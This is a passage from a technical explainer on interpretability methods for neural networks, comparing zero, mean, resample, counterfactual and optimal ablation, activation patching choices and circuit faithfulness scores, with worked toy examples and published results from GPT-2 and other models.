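5. It averages the loss, a measure of error, over many reference inputs and compares it with the intact model's loss.

The score puts the intact model's loss at 100% and the loss with randomly shuffled labels at 0%. Redwood tried the method on induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. In a two-layer model, the usual simple account of these heads recovered only 35% of the performance, which rose to 86% when the researchers let information flow along more routes. Ordinary ablation would not have shown how much the simple account left out. But such scores are hard to interpret. "I don't really know what those numbers mean," one of the method's developers wrote a few months later.

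A false explanation can also score well if gains on some inputs cancel losses on others. Suppose a network should add several numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. Someone wrongly proposes that the network ignores the last number. Resampling that number leaves it unchanged half the time, so the error stays at 2. Otherwise, the answer rises or falls by 2, and the error becomes 4 or 0. The average error is still 2, so the false explanation passes. Comparing individual outputs would reveal the changes that the average hides.

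Resampling can even add information that the model lacks. *Causal scrubbing* describes a game in which a model receives a number and must guess the last bit of its hash, a scrambled code that the model cannot compute. In easy rounds, a right guess gains 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, while in hard rounds a right guess gains 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" scores 0. The best strategy is to guess in easy rounds and decline in hard ones, which averages 0.25 points per round if both kinds are equally common.

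Now suppose someone claims that the model answers hard rounds correctly. Under this explanation, a hard round whose answer is 1 is interchangeable with an easy round in which the model guesses 1. The algorithm therefore replaces half of the model's "I don't know" answers in hard rounds with correct ones. The average score rises to about 2.6, although the explanation is false.

Similar problems can arise in real networks. In the indirect object task, some of GPT-2 small's attention heads make the correct name less likely. If an explanation omits these heads, the algorithm can scramble their output, and the resulting improvement in performance can hide the loss from other omissions. Redwood suggests having an opponent add details to an explanation and checking whether the score changes, but it has no general way to combine two explanations with different structures.

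### When zero or the mean is the better choice

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value to the model, since there is no general reason to expect it to be neutral. However, some units are normally zero, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of many features, most of which are zero on any given token. Zero is therefore a natural value for a feature, and it means that the feature is absent.

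Resampling sparse features can mean replacing every value, zeros included, or replacing only the positive values with other positive ones. The first method can turn a feature on where it was absent, while the second changes only how strongly it is present. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tried both, and in GPT-2 one summary figure for the 50 top-ranked features was 4% with the first method and 83% with the second. Researchers therefore need to say whether they replace the zeros.

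Training with dropout can also make zero a neutral replacement value. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero, so later layers learn to cope with missing components. Li and Janson accept that zero ablation then measures the loss of information accurately. But dropout also encourages many components to share each job, which makes it harder to locate where each job is done. Redwood adds that it is rarely clear how a model handles dropout internally.

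In models whose average activations are close to zero, the choice between zero and the mean hardly matters. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the performance drops from the two methods. Their correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 for most of the models, but only 0.541 for GPT-2, whose average activations often differ from zero. Even when the two methods agree, zero may be a value that a unit never takes, as with a unit that alternates between −5 and 5 and so has a mean of zero.

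Zero also suits a researcher who wants to know the effect of removing a component entirely. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an attention head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Mean ablation removes only the variation, while zero ablation removes both. The study uses zero ablation to switch off a group of heads completely, and treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs those heads under complete removal. This is the relevant test for an engineer who plans to delete the heads and run the smaller model.

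The mean has an advantage when resampling would push the model toward one particular wrong answer. Suppose a single component decides between two equally common labels by setting the logit difference to 5 for one and −5 for the other. Mean ablation makes the model give each label a probability of 0.5, as a sensible model would without that component's information. The log loss (minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right label) is then 0.69. Resampling inserts the wrong label's value half the time, which makes the model more than 99% sure of the wrong answer, so the average loss is about 2.5. In Li and Janson's version of the example, the model is completely certain, so a single wrong draw makes the loss infinite.

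The mean is the best constant when later computation is linear in the component's output and the loss is squared distance. Transformers are far from linear, and the example of |a − 2| shows that the mean can be a very poor replacement even in a very small nonlinear network.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson describe two ways a replacement can harm performance, which they call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the current input that later components need. Spoofing inserts misleading information. The inserted value may make the network treat the input as a different one, as in the two-label example. It may also conflict with the information in other components, creating a combination that never occurred in training.

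Both kinds of harm occur when a researcher resamples activations across the varied sentences of the indirect object task. For example, a sentence in which Alice and Bob find a bone at a store may receive activations from one in which Charlie and David have a long argument. The network loses the information about which name was repeated and also receives information about different words at nearly every position.

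Swapping in all the information from another input involves spoofing, yet the resulting state is natural because the network simply processes that other input. An unnatural value causes no spoofing if later components respond to it exactly as they did to the original. Li and Janson therefore consider spoofing a more precise concern than being off distribution. A measure of how much the model depends on the component's information should count only the harm from deletion.

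### The constant that does the least harm

Their method is based on the question of how well the model could do without any information from the component. An ablation is total if the replacement value is statistically independent of the current input. Zero, mean and resample ablation are total, but counterfactual-input ablation is not, because the matched input depends on the current one and may contain useful information about it.

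For a constant a, let g(a) be the average loss when a replaces the component's activation on every input:

g(a) = average over inputs x of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the intact model's output, M(x, a) is its output with the replacement, and L measures the distance between them. Optimal ablation uses the constant a* that minimizes g. The loss gap is the increase in loss that an ablation causes. When the replacement is a constant a, the loss gap equals g(a), because the intact model's distance from itself is zero.

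Li and Janson prove that no other total ablation has a smaller gap. Any such method uses either a constant or a value drawn at random, independently of the input, so its expected loss is an average of g(a) over the values it may use. That average cannot be lower than g(a*), the minimum of g. In the |a − 2| example with squared error, g(0) and g(2) are both 1, while g(1) and g(3) are 0.

If two methods both delete all information about the input but one does more harm, the extra harm cannot come from the deletion. Li and Janson attribute it to spoofing. In practice they can only approximate a*, by starting from the mean and adjusting the constant step by step to reduce the loss, so the measured gap may be somewhat larger than the true minimum.

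They tested the method on the indirect object task by ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, one at a time. Their loss was the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual-input ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
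| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual input | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

By this measure, about nine tenths of the harm from zeroing a typical component is unrelated to the information it carries. The optimal gap is provably no larger than the zero, mean and resample gaps, so only the size of the difference is informative. The rank correlation of 0.907 is more independent support, because the search for the constants did not use matched inputs, yet optimal ablation ranks the components much as counterfactual-input ablation does. However, the two methods disagree sharply about some components. The median component has nearly the same gap under both, but the average gap is more than eight times as large with counterfactual inputs, so a few components must account for most of the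 difference.

Li and Janson also tested whole circuits with optimal constants. With circuits of 1,000 connections on the same task, the loss gap was 32% lower than with counterfactual inputs, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, they replaced the subject's token vectors with a constant instead of adding noise, then restored groups of five attention layers at the last token. The constant separated important layers from unimportant ones more clearly than noise did. The most effective group recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2% under noise, while groups centered on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0%.

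A later comparison in *MIB* was less favorable to optimized constants. Mueller and colleagues searched for circuits using different replacement values and scored how far each circuit's behavior was from the full model's, with 0 as a perfect score. For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, a standard search method scored 0.03 with counterfactual inputs, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimized constants. The scoring also used counterfactual inputs, which favored circuits found with them. On a model trained to contain a known circuit, where 1 is a perfect score, counterfactual inputs did worst, with 0.73 compared with 0.78 for means and 0.77 for optimized constants. Mueller and colleagues trained their constants before the search, whereas Li and Janson adjusted theirs during it. Mueller and colleagues found Li and Janson's method, optimal ablation, too slow for larger models.

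### Where the optimal constant can lie

The definition doesn't require the optimal constant to be a natural state, because the search covers every possible value and minimizes only the loss. In the |a − 2| example, only 1 and 3 give the right output, so the search finds one of them, and both happen to be natural.

The network |h1 − h2| from the previous section gives a different result. Its output should always be 0, and h2 is 0 on half of the inputs and 1 on the others. If a constant c replaces h1, the average squared error is (c² + (1 − c)²)/2, which is smallest at c = 0.5. h1 never takes this value, and it makes the network output 0.5, which the intact network never does. The error is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for resampling, because half the time resampling makes the output 1. Li and Janson expect good constants to be compromises between possible inputs, as 0.5 is here. Such a constant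 may be the least misleading value available, but it doesn't have to resemble anything the component produces.

A low loss does not show that the network reached its answer by the usual route either. In Redwood's example with three modules, zero would be close to the optimal constant for M2 because it activates M3. The gap would be small, which correctly shows that the model can manage without M2, but not that M2 normally does nothing. Li and Janson acknowledge that their constants may activate unused mechanisms. They think this is unlikely to happen much on complex tasks, since keeping spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity.

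Their implementation searches for an attention head's constant only within the small part of the residual stream that the head can write to. This excludes values that the head cannot produce, but the search can still choose one that the head never produces in practice. Tests of whole circuits allow more freedom because the search adjusts the constants for all the ablated components together, which can mean about 18,000 adjustable numbers in GPT-2 small.

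A researcher could restrict the search to activations recorded on real inputs and choose the one that gives the lowest average loss. The best recorded value does at least as well as resampling from the same recordings, by the same reasoning as in the proof. Generative models trained on natural activations allow a more flexible restriction. But a constant that is natural by itself can still conflict with the rest of the network. The recorded values for h1 are 0 and 1, and with either choice h1 disagrees with h2 on half of the inputs.

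## Repeat the test with a different replacement value

A researcher who is unsure about a replacement value can repeat the ablation with another one and see which findings hold. In published comparisons, the numbers sometimes change but the conclusion stays the same. In other cases, a component that looks decisive under one method looks unimportant, or even harmful, under another.

### Noise and token replacement

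In 2023, Zhang and Nanda made an early systematic comparison for activation patching. They restored the same clean values each time but corrupted the prompt in one of two ways. The first added noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, as Meng and colleagues had done. The second, token replacement, swapped the key words for similar ones with the same number of tokens, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Token replacement gives an ordinary prompt, so the corrupted run is in a natural state, whereas no prompt produces the noised vectors.

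They first looked at factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts. At the subject's last token, they restored the outputs of five neighboring MLP layers at a time. Under noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, in the region where Meng and colleagues had located factual recall, but under token replacement the peak barely stood out. The peak was two to five times as high under noise, depending on how many layers they restored together. They do not conclude that the noise result is an illusion, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, token replacement gave the sharper peak instead.

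Restoring several layers together also made the peak higher. When Zhang and Nanda restored the layers one at a time and added up the effects, the total was usually well below the joint effect. With Meng and colleagues' settings, the joint peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the peak of the summed effects. The layers may have an effect together that none has alone, and restoring them all stops corrupted information from passing between them. The result therefore describes a group of layers and does not show that layer 16 is the site of recall.

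For the indirect object task, they corrupted only the second mention of the repeated name. Token replacement turns "John gave a drink to" into "Mary gave a drink to", which changes the right answer from Mary to John. They restored each attention head in turn and counted it as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. When they measured effects by the probability of the original answer, the two kinds of corruption led to different heads:

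| Heads in the known circuit | Detected with token replacement | Detected with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers, which copy the answer to the output | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Duplicate token heads, which detect the repeated name | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Induction heads, which also help to detect it | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| S-inhibition heads, which steer attention away from it | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Negative name movers, which make the right name less likely | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

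Noise also made a helpful head appear to hurt performance. On ordinary prompts, this first-layer head attends from the second mention of the name to the first, which helps signal the repetition. The head reads the noised vectors directly, and under noise its usual attention pattern largely disappeared.

The name movers' attention may explain why the methods disagree. On clean prompts, these heads gave the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. Token replacement kept this pattern with the two names' roles swapped, but noise spread the attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. When Zhang and Nanda restored the S-inhibition heads, which largely determine what the name movers attend to, the score was 1.04 under token replacement and 0.49 under noise, where 1 is full recovery of the logit difference.

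The noise probably also corrupted other information reaching the name movers, which restoring the S-inhibition heads could not repair. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence for this explanation tentative. Someone who saw only the noise result could instead conclude that the S-inhibition heads account for about half of the behavior. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement wherever possible, and noise only when no similar words of the same length exist.

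They found that two other choices also mattered. The first was which words to corrupt. When they changed the other name and the first mention of the repeated one, almost every method found all three name movers. Patching traces whatever differs between the two runs, and here the names differed.

The choice of measure also affected which heads were detected. Under token replacement, the corrupted run gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower that probability by at most 0.03. A head counted as detected only if the drop was almost that large, and one of the two negative name movers was missed as a result. Both were detected with the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

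### One circuit with many scores

Tests of whole circuits involve still more choices. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six:

1. the size of the parts, such as layers, heads or neurons
2. whether to replace a part's whole output, one connection between two parts, or a whole path from input to output
3. the replacement value
4. whether to replace it at every token position or only at some
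5. whether to damage a clean run or restore a corrupted one
6. whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

A researcher can replace a component's output everywhere it is read, or only in its connection to one other component. Suppose components A and B write the vectors a and b into the residual stream, and components C and D both read the sum a + b. If the researcher replaces A's output with ã, both C and D read ã + b. If the researcher replaces only the connection from A to C, then C reads ã + b and D still reads a + b.

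Wang and colleagues described their circuit for the indirect object task as a set of connections between heads at particular token positions, but they tested it by replacing the whole outputs of the heads outside it. This kept every connection among the included heads, even those the description leaves out. When Miller and colleagues replaced the omitted connections instead, the circuit's median score rose from around the published 87% to well over 100%. In their blog post of the same title, they put the average close to 150%.

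A score over 100% means that the isolated circuit favors the right name more strongly than the whole model does, so it is not a better result than 100%. The omitted parts must normally weaken that tendency. Miller and colleagues find the score worrying because replacing connections at the specified positions is the test that best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it.

The score also depended on the replacement value. Values from individual control prompts gave lower scores than averages over such prompts, although the difference was statistically clear only when the researchers replaced whole outputs. Ablating at every token position, instead of only where the description allows it, consistently lowered the scores.

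The score rose as Miller and colleagues averaged over more control prompts, and they needed only about four to reproduce the published 87%. They hypothesize that an average over a few prompts still favors the particular names in those prompts and so pushes the model toward specific wrong answers. In Li and Janson's terms, ablating with such an average would involve spoofing as well as deletion.

The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 1 on one prompt and 5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 on both. Both average 3, so the circuit scores 100%. But the circuit recovers 300% of the model's logit difference on the first prompt and 60% on the second, which averages to 180%. Wang and colleagues divided one average by the other, and Miller and colleagues obtained much higher scores when they averaged the percentages.

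The single figure is also an average over prompts with very different scores. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. The circuit reproduces the model's behavior on average but not on many individual prompts, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

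Two other circuits were just as sensitive. One, in a four-layer model, predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. Its discoverers reported that it chose the right name 58% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model. Miller and colleagues found that this figure fell sharply when they restricted the circuit to its stated token positions. They also found that the score for the connections was much higher when they used means instead of individual values.

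The other circuit, in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Its discoverers had tested it using means as replacement values. When Miller and colleagues used values from other prompts instead, its accuracy dropped to zero. They explain that a mean removes the information, so the model guesses and is right a third of the time. A value from another athlete's prompt pushes the model toward a different sport, which is always wrong.

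### An edge that carries only position

In trained models, nobody knows the true circuit independently of such tests. Miller and colleagues therefore used tiny transformers whose weights a compiler had generated from a known program. One of them reads a string and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Only one of its attention heads contributes to the output. That head receives a direct connection from the input, and it uses only the position of each character from that connection.

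Suppose the third character is "x" in one string and "b" in another. The input vectors at that position encode (x, 3) and (b, 3).

- Resampling the connection replaces (x, 3) with (b, 3). The head ignores the letter on this connection, and the position is still 3, so the output stays the same. By this test, the connection is not part of the circuit.
- Zero ablation removes the position along with the letter. The head no longer knows which characters come before which, and the output is wrong. By this test, the connection belongs to the circuit.

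Mean ablation can give either answer, because an average taken separately at each position still encodes a 3 at the third character, while an average over all positions does not.

This ambiguity had affected an earlier comparison of automatic search methods. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues tested three algorithms on two compiled models, using the circuits required under zero ablation as the correct answers. But the algorithms used resampling or an approximation to it, so they left out connections like the one above and appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuits by resampling and applied all three algorithms to connections, each algorithm recovered the circuits perfectly.

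### Each method answers its own question

From this case, Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone does not define a best circuit, because "the ablation partly determines the task". In the compiled model, researchers have to decide whether working out the positions is part of the task. Similarly, in the indirect object task, zero ablation would require the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Replacing activations with their means over prompts with three names preserves the model's general tendency to output a name, so the circuit only has to select which name.

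A commenter on the blog post replied that there is a correct ablation once the question is clear enough. According to the commenter, zero ablation suits asking how to reproduce a behavior from scratch, resampling suits asking what typically happens over a set of inputs, and worst-case guarantees require looking for the most damaging replacement. The authors answered that this was what they had meant. They also accepted the correction that "mean ablation" is incomplete without a reference distribution, since a mean over ordinary web text removes the expectation of a name much as zero does.

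The same reader regarded mean ablation as a way to approximate resampling with less compute. If the circuit's values are x, the replacement values are y and the output is f(x, y), mean ablation computes f(x, average of y). Resampling many times and averaging the results gives the average of f(x, y). The two are equal when f is linear in y, but they can differ widely otherwise, as in the previous section's |a − 2| example.

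### When disagreement undermines a claim

Disagreement is harmless if the methods remove different information and that difference explains the results. In the compiled model, the head needs the positions it receives over the connection, but those positions don't vary between strings. A researcher who reports both facts has learned more than one test would have shown.

A changed score can also be harmless when the claim does not depend on it. The original study of the sports circuit was meant to locate the recall within the model. Miller and colleagues ablated the circuit itself, which destroyed the model's performance whether they used means or resampled values. The claim about location therefore still holds, although a claim that the circuit can do the task by itself would not.

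Disagreement between replacement values undermines a claim about what information a component carries. Suppose someone claims that a head carries the subject's name. Zero ablation of the head harms the model, but swapping in the head's values from prompts with other names has no effect. These results show that later components need some output from the head, but not that they use the name. A change in the sign of the effect is also a warning. The first-layer head that appeared to hurt performance under noise had lost its normal attention pattern, so the result does not describe what the head usually does.

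Repeating the test is most likely to undermine a claim to have found the complete mechanism. If a diagram of connections scores 87% under one reasonable test and about 150% under a test that follows the diagram more closely, the diagram is incomplete.

Two methods can agree without independently confirming a result. In Redwood Research's example with a fallback module, zero and the mean were the same value, so both gave the same misleading result. Combining methods that go wrong in different ways, such as mean ablation and resampling, is more informative. Before the second run, the researcher should write down what each method removes and what result to expect, because almost any disagreement can be explained afterwards.

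### A robustness check from 2026

Recent studies sometimes include a second ablation as a routine check. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, from May 2026, examined circuits for six tasks, ranging from two-digit addition to science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. It tested whether the same parts recur across examples of a task, and whether a task's circuit matters more to that task than to others.

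Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs were similar across examples but not specific to their tasks. Under one search method, 89% of a typical example's circuit consisted of parts shared by at least half of the examples. But ablating another task's circuit did almost as much harm as ablating the task's own. When circuits were made of single neurons, only about 4% of a typical circuit was shared, but ablating a task's own circuit did far more harm than ablating another's.

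The main experiments used zero ablation. The researchers repeated them with the zeros replaced by means over the corrupted prompts of the task they were testing. In the table below, necessity is the accuracy lost by ablating the circuit minus the accuracy lost by ablating a random set of the same size, as a share of the intact model's accuracy. The specificity gap is how many more percentage points of accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated than when another task's is. EAP-IG and RelP are search methods that use gradients to estimate the effects of patching.

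| Parts and search method | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The contrast between larger parts (heads and MLPs) and smaller ones (neurons) remains when the replacement value changes. The accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for heads and MLPs, and correlations of 0.86 and 0.80 for neurons. The largest exceptions were neuron circuits that RelP found in two versions of a Llama model. Their necessity fell from 0.49 to 0.36 in one version and from 0.48 to 0.39 in the other.

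This is good evidence for the general pattern, but weaker evidence about which parts belong in a circuit. The researchers changed the replacement value only when they tested the circuits, not when they searched for them. They also compared only zero and the mean, not resampling. The search method mattered much more. For the same task, the two methods shared only 23% of the heads and MLPs that either found. Circuits for two different tasks, both found with EAP-IG, overlapped by 56%. The two methods also estimate patching in opposite directions, which may account for some of the difference. It is therefore safer to claim that circuits of heads and MLPs are not very specific than to claim that these particular heads perform the task.

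### Weight-sparse circuits and their critics

Some researchers defend mean ablation on principle. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes (single neurons or channels) that kept the error below a target when all other nodes were frozen at their averages over the training data.

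These circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same performance in ordinary models. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. When Gao and colleagues did the reverse, ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact, performance collapsed.

They respond to the three objections that Redwood Research raised against mean ablation:

- An unnatural value in an irrelevant node matters only if the circuit depends on that node. Even then, it should harm performance much more often than it helps.
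- Unpredictable effects on performance should on average make the circuits look worse, so they are unlikely to make the models seem easier to interpret than they are.
- The mean may remove variation that the model relies on. The reverse test makes this less likely to be a serious problem, though it does not rule it out.

They argue in favor of means over the training data because these give more complete circuits than patching between matched prompts. In one task, the model must track whether a variable holds a set or a string. It first copies the variable's name to the place where the code sets the type, and later uses the name to find that place. The matched prompts differ in the variable's type but share its name, so patching between them doesn't reveal the copying step. Replacing activations with a mean over the training data removes the name, so the circuit has to include that step.

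Gao and colleagues accept that their circuits do not meet the standard of causal scrubbing. Under that standard, if a node is irrelevant, replacing its value with any value it takes on the training data should work as well as replacing it with the mean. In early experiments, this standard was much harder to meet.

A replication in February 2026 was more critical. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Jacob Drori trained two-layer models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse weights usually lead to smaller circuits. Zero ablation gave smaller circuits than mean ablation in nearly every comparison, so Drori used it for the rest of the work. A researcher who had run similar experiments replied that theirs had generally shown the opposite. Drori also found several signs that the search creates mechanisms the intact model does not use.

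The first came from a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to continue a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods" with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10. Since the method can find a circuit for a behavior the model was never trained to show, low error alone does not prove that a circuit is real.

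Other circuits worked differently from the intact model. In one, a head that normally attends strongly to the name attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because it kept only nodes that respond to names, so the other words contributed almost nothing. Some nodes also changed roles, including one that distinguished questions from statements inside the circuit but not in the full model.

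Drori's clearest test used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right continuation is "him", for Leo. The search used only prompts whose two names had different genders. On such prompts, a model can get the right answer either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. These two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The intact model was right on 81% of same-gender prompts, so it must mostly follow the first rule. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target error. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs gave the right answer a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, as the second rule would.

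These results weaken the argument that unnatural values usually do harm. The claim may hold for a fixed set of ablations, but the algorithm tries many sets and keeps whichever gives the lowest error, so it can pick out the unusual combinations that help. In a comment on Drori's post, another researcher reported a similar problem, in which a search ablates several important nodes whose effects cancel.

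One such shortcut uses normalization. Before a transformer computes its logits, it rescales the final vector to a standard length. Suppose the part of the vector that favors the right answer has size 1 and the whole vector has length 10, so the rescaled part is 0.1. If ablation reduces that part to 0.5 but shrinks the whole vector to length 1, the rescaled part is 0.5, so half the original contribution has five times the effect. When Drori fixed the scaling at the intact model's values, the circuits became much larger. On same-gender prompts, they followed a larger model more closely but a smaller one less closely, so this shortcut explains only part of the problem.

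Drori's evidence concerns zero ablation, so it does not directly refute the defense of mean ablation. In hindsight, Drori thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though it would have taken about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. Drori criticizes the search algorithm and leaves open whether training with sparse weights is a good idea.

The researcher who described the canceling effects suggested letting an opponent choose which nodes outside the circuit to ablate, to make the error as large as possible. A circuit that relies on a lucky combination of ablations would then fail. The opponent must choose the same nodes for a whole batch of prompts, since otherwise it could make a faithful circuit fail by exploiting random noise in single prompts.

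## Check whether the altered state is off distribution and whether that matters

Repeating a test with another replacement value shows how much the result depends on that choice. A researcher can also measure how far the altered state is from natural states and check whether the difference affects the claim. Grant and colleagues, who study both questions, point out that researchers often don't test whether their altered states are realistic, even though some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

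### Natural parts in an unnatural combination

In Grant and colleagues' example, the natural states lie in a disc of radius r. Patching combines the first coordinate u₁ of one state with the second coordinate v₂ of another, and the resulting point is outside the disc when u₁² + v₂² > r². This happens in about 9% of swaps if both original states are equally likely to be anywhere in the disc, and in half of swaps if they are equally likely to be anywhere on its edge.

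The general theorem is that if swapping coordinate values between natural states always produces another natural state, the set of natural states must contain every combination of the values its coordinates take. To prove this, we can build any such combination by starting with a natural state that has the right first value, then copying each remaining value from a natural state that has it. Since no swap leaves the set, the finished combination must be in it. The network |h1 − h2| fails this condition because h1 and h2 agree on every input.

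Checking one component at a time cannot detect a bad combination of values, such as a resampled value that conflicts with the values of the other components.

Grant and colleagues give an example in which such a mismatch looks like a successful experiment. A layer computes y = p − q + (s + t)/2, and the network's decision depends on the sign of y. On every natural input p equals q, so only s and t affect the decision. One input gives (p, q, s, t) = (1, 1, 1, 1) and y = 1, and another gives (3, 3, −1, −1) and y = −1. Copying only q from the second input into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. The decision now matches that of the second input, so q appears to carry the information that determines it. Copying p and q together has no effect. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models, though it could arise when a layer's inputs vary in only a few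 directions.

### Three common methods measured

To see whether unnatural states also occur in language models, Grant and colleagues measured three widely used interventions:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions. They used 100 contexts and four token positions in Llama 3 8B Instruct.
- Sparse autoencoder reconstruction replaces an activation with the autoencoder's approximation of it. They compared 2,000 reconstructions from layer 25 of the same model with natural activations.
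- Distributed alignment search learns new coordinates for the activations, so that one group of coordinates corresponds to a variable in a proposed algorithm, and then swaps that group between inputs. They compared 1,000 altered activations with 1,000 natural ones in a 7-billion-parameter model.

Grant and colleagues mainly used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to form the other. For all three methods, the distance between altered and natural activations was larger than a baseline distance between natural ones. The methods still produced the intended behavior with high accuracy, and Grant and colleagues stress that the measurements do not make the methods invalid.

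The earth mover's distance treats all directions alike, including those that have no effect on the output. In a separate test on an artificial classification task, Grant and colleagues measured it only along directions that affect the output. Across 30 trained alignments, an increase of 0.1 in this distance was associated with a drop of 3.4 percentage points in intervention accuracy, and the distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. The errors around the fitted line are very skewed, so a few poor alignments may be largely responsible for this relationship.

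### A hidden pathway in a four-input network

Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural states harmless if it doesn't affect the computation the claim is about. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway (a part of the network that is inactive in natural states) or causes a change that appears only in other contexts. The same departure can be harmless for one claim and pernicious for another.

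Their example of a hidden pathway is a network with four inputs and three hidden units. Each unit uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃. A positive score means class A, and a score of 0 means class B. Each class has two natural states. The average A state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average B state is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so mean-difference patching from B to A adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

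| State | Inputs | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, natural | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2, natural | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1, natural | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2, natural | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Midpoint of A1 and A2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

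Both patches change the decision to A, as expected if the added vector carries class A. But patched B1 gets its whole score from u₃, which is 0 in every natural state. Here u₃ becomes active because x₄ is −0.5, a value it never takes naturally. This patch therefore produces the expected answer through a mechanism that the network does not normally use.

Grant and colleagues' claim that the patch changes the decision only by activating this hidden pathway is true only of B1. Patched B2 has the same three hidden values as A1, including an active u₁. Any later layer that takes input only from these units will respond to patched B2 exactly as it does to A1, so the departure is harmless for claims about such layers.

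However, patched B2 is still misleading for a claim about how the inputs produce class A. Without the 0.25 that x₄ contributes, u₁ would be 0. But x₄ is always 0 in natural A states, so the change to A depends on a value left over from class B. Grant and colleagues suggest checking which units become active, but that would reveal only the problem with B1.

### The average of two natural states

Grant and colleagues suggest another safeguard, projecting a patched state onto the convex hull of the natural class-A states (the set of all their weighted averages). Here the hull is the straight line from A1 to A2, and both patched states project onto its midpoint. After the projection, u₃ is inactive and the decision is no longer A. Grant and colleagues conclude that the patch worked through an unnatural activation rather than a genuine mechanism.

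The conclusion about u₃ in B1 is correct, but the projection is poor evidence for it. The midpoint scores 0, so the network does not assign it to class A even though it is the average of two natural A states. A patch that projects to this point loses its effect no matter which unit produced it. In B2, the projection also turns off u₁, which does contribute to class A naturally.

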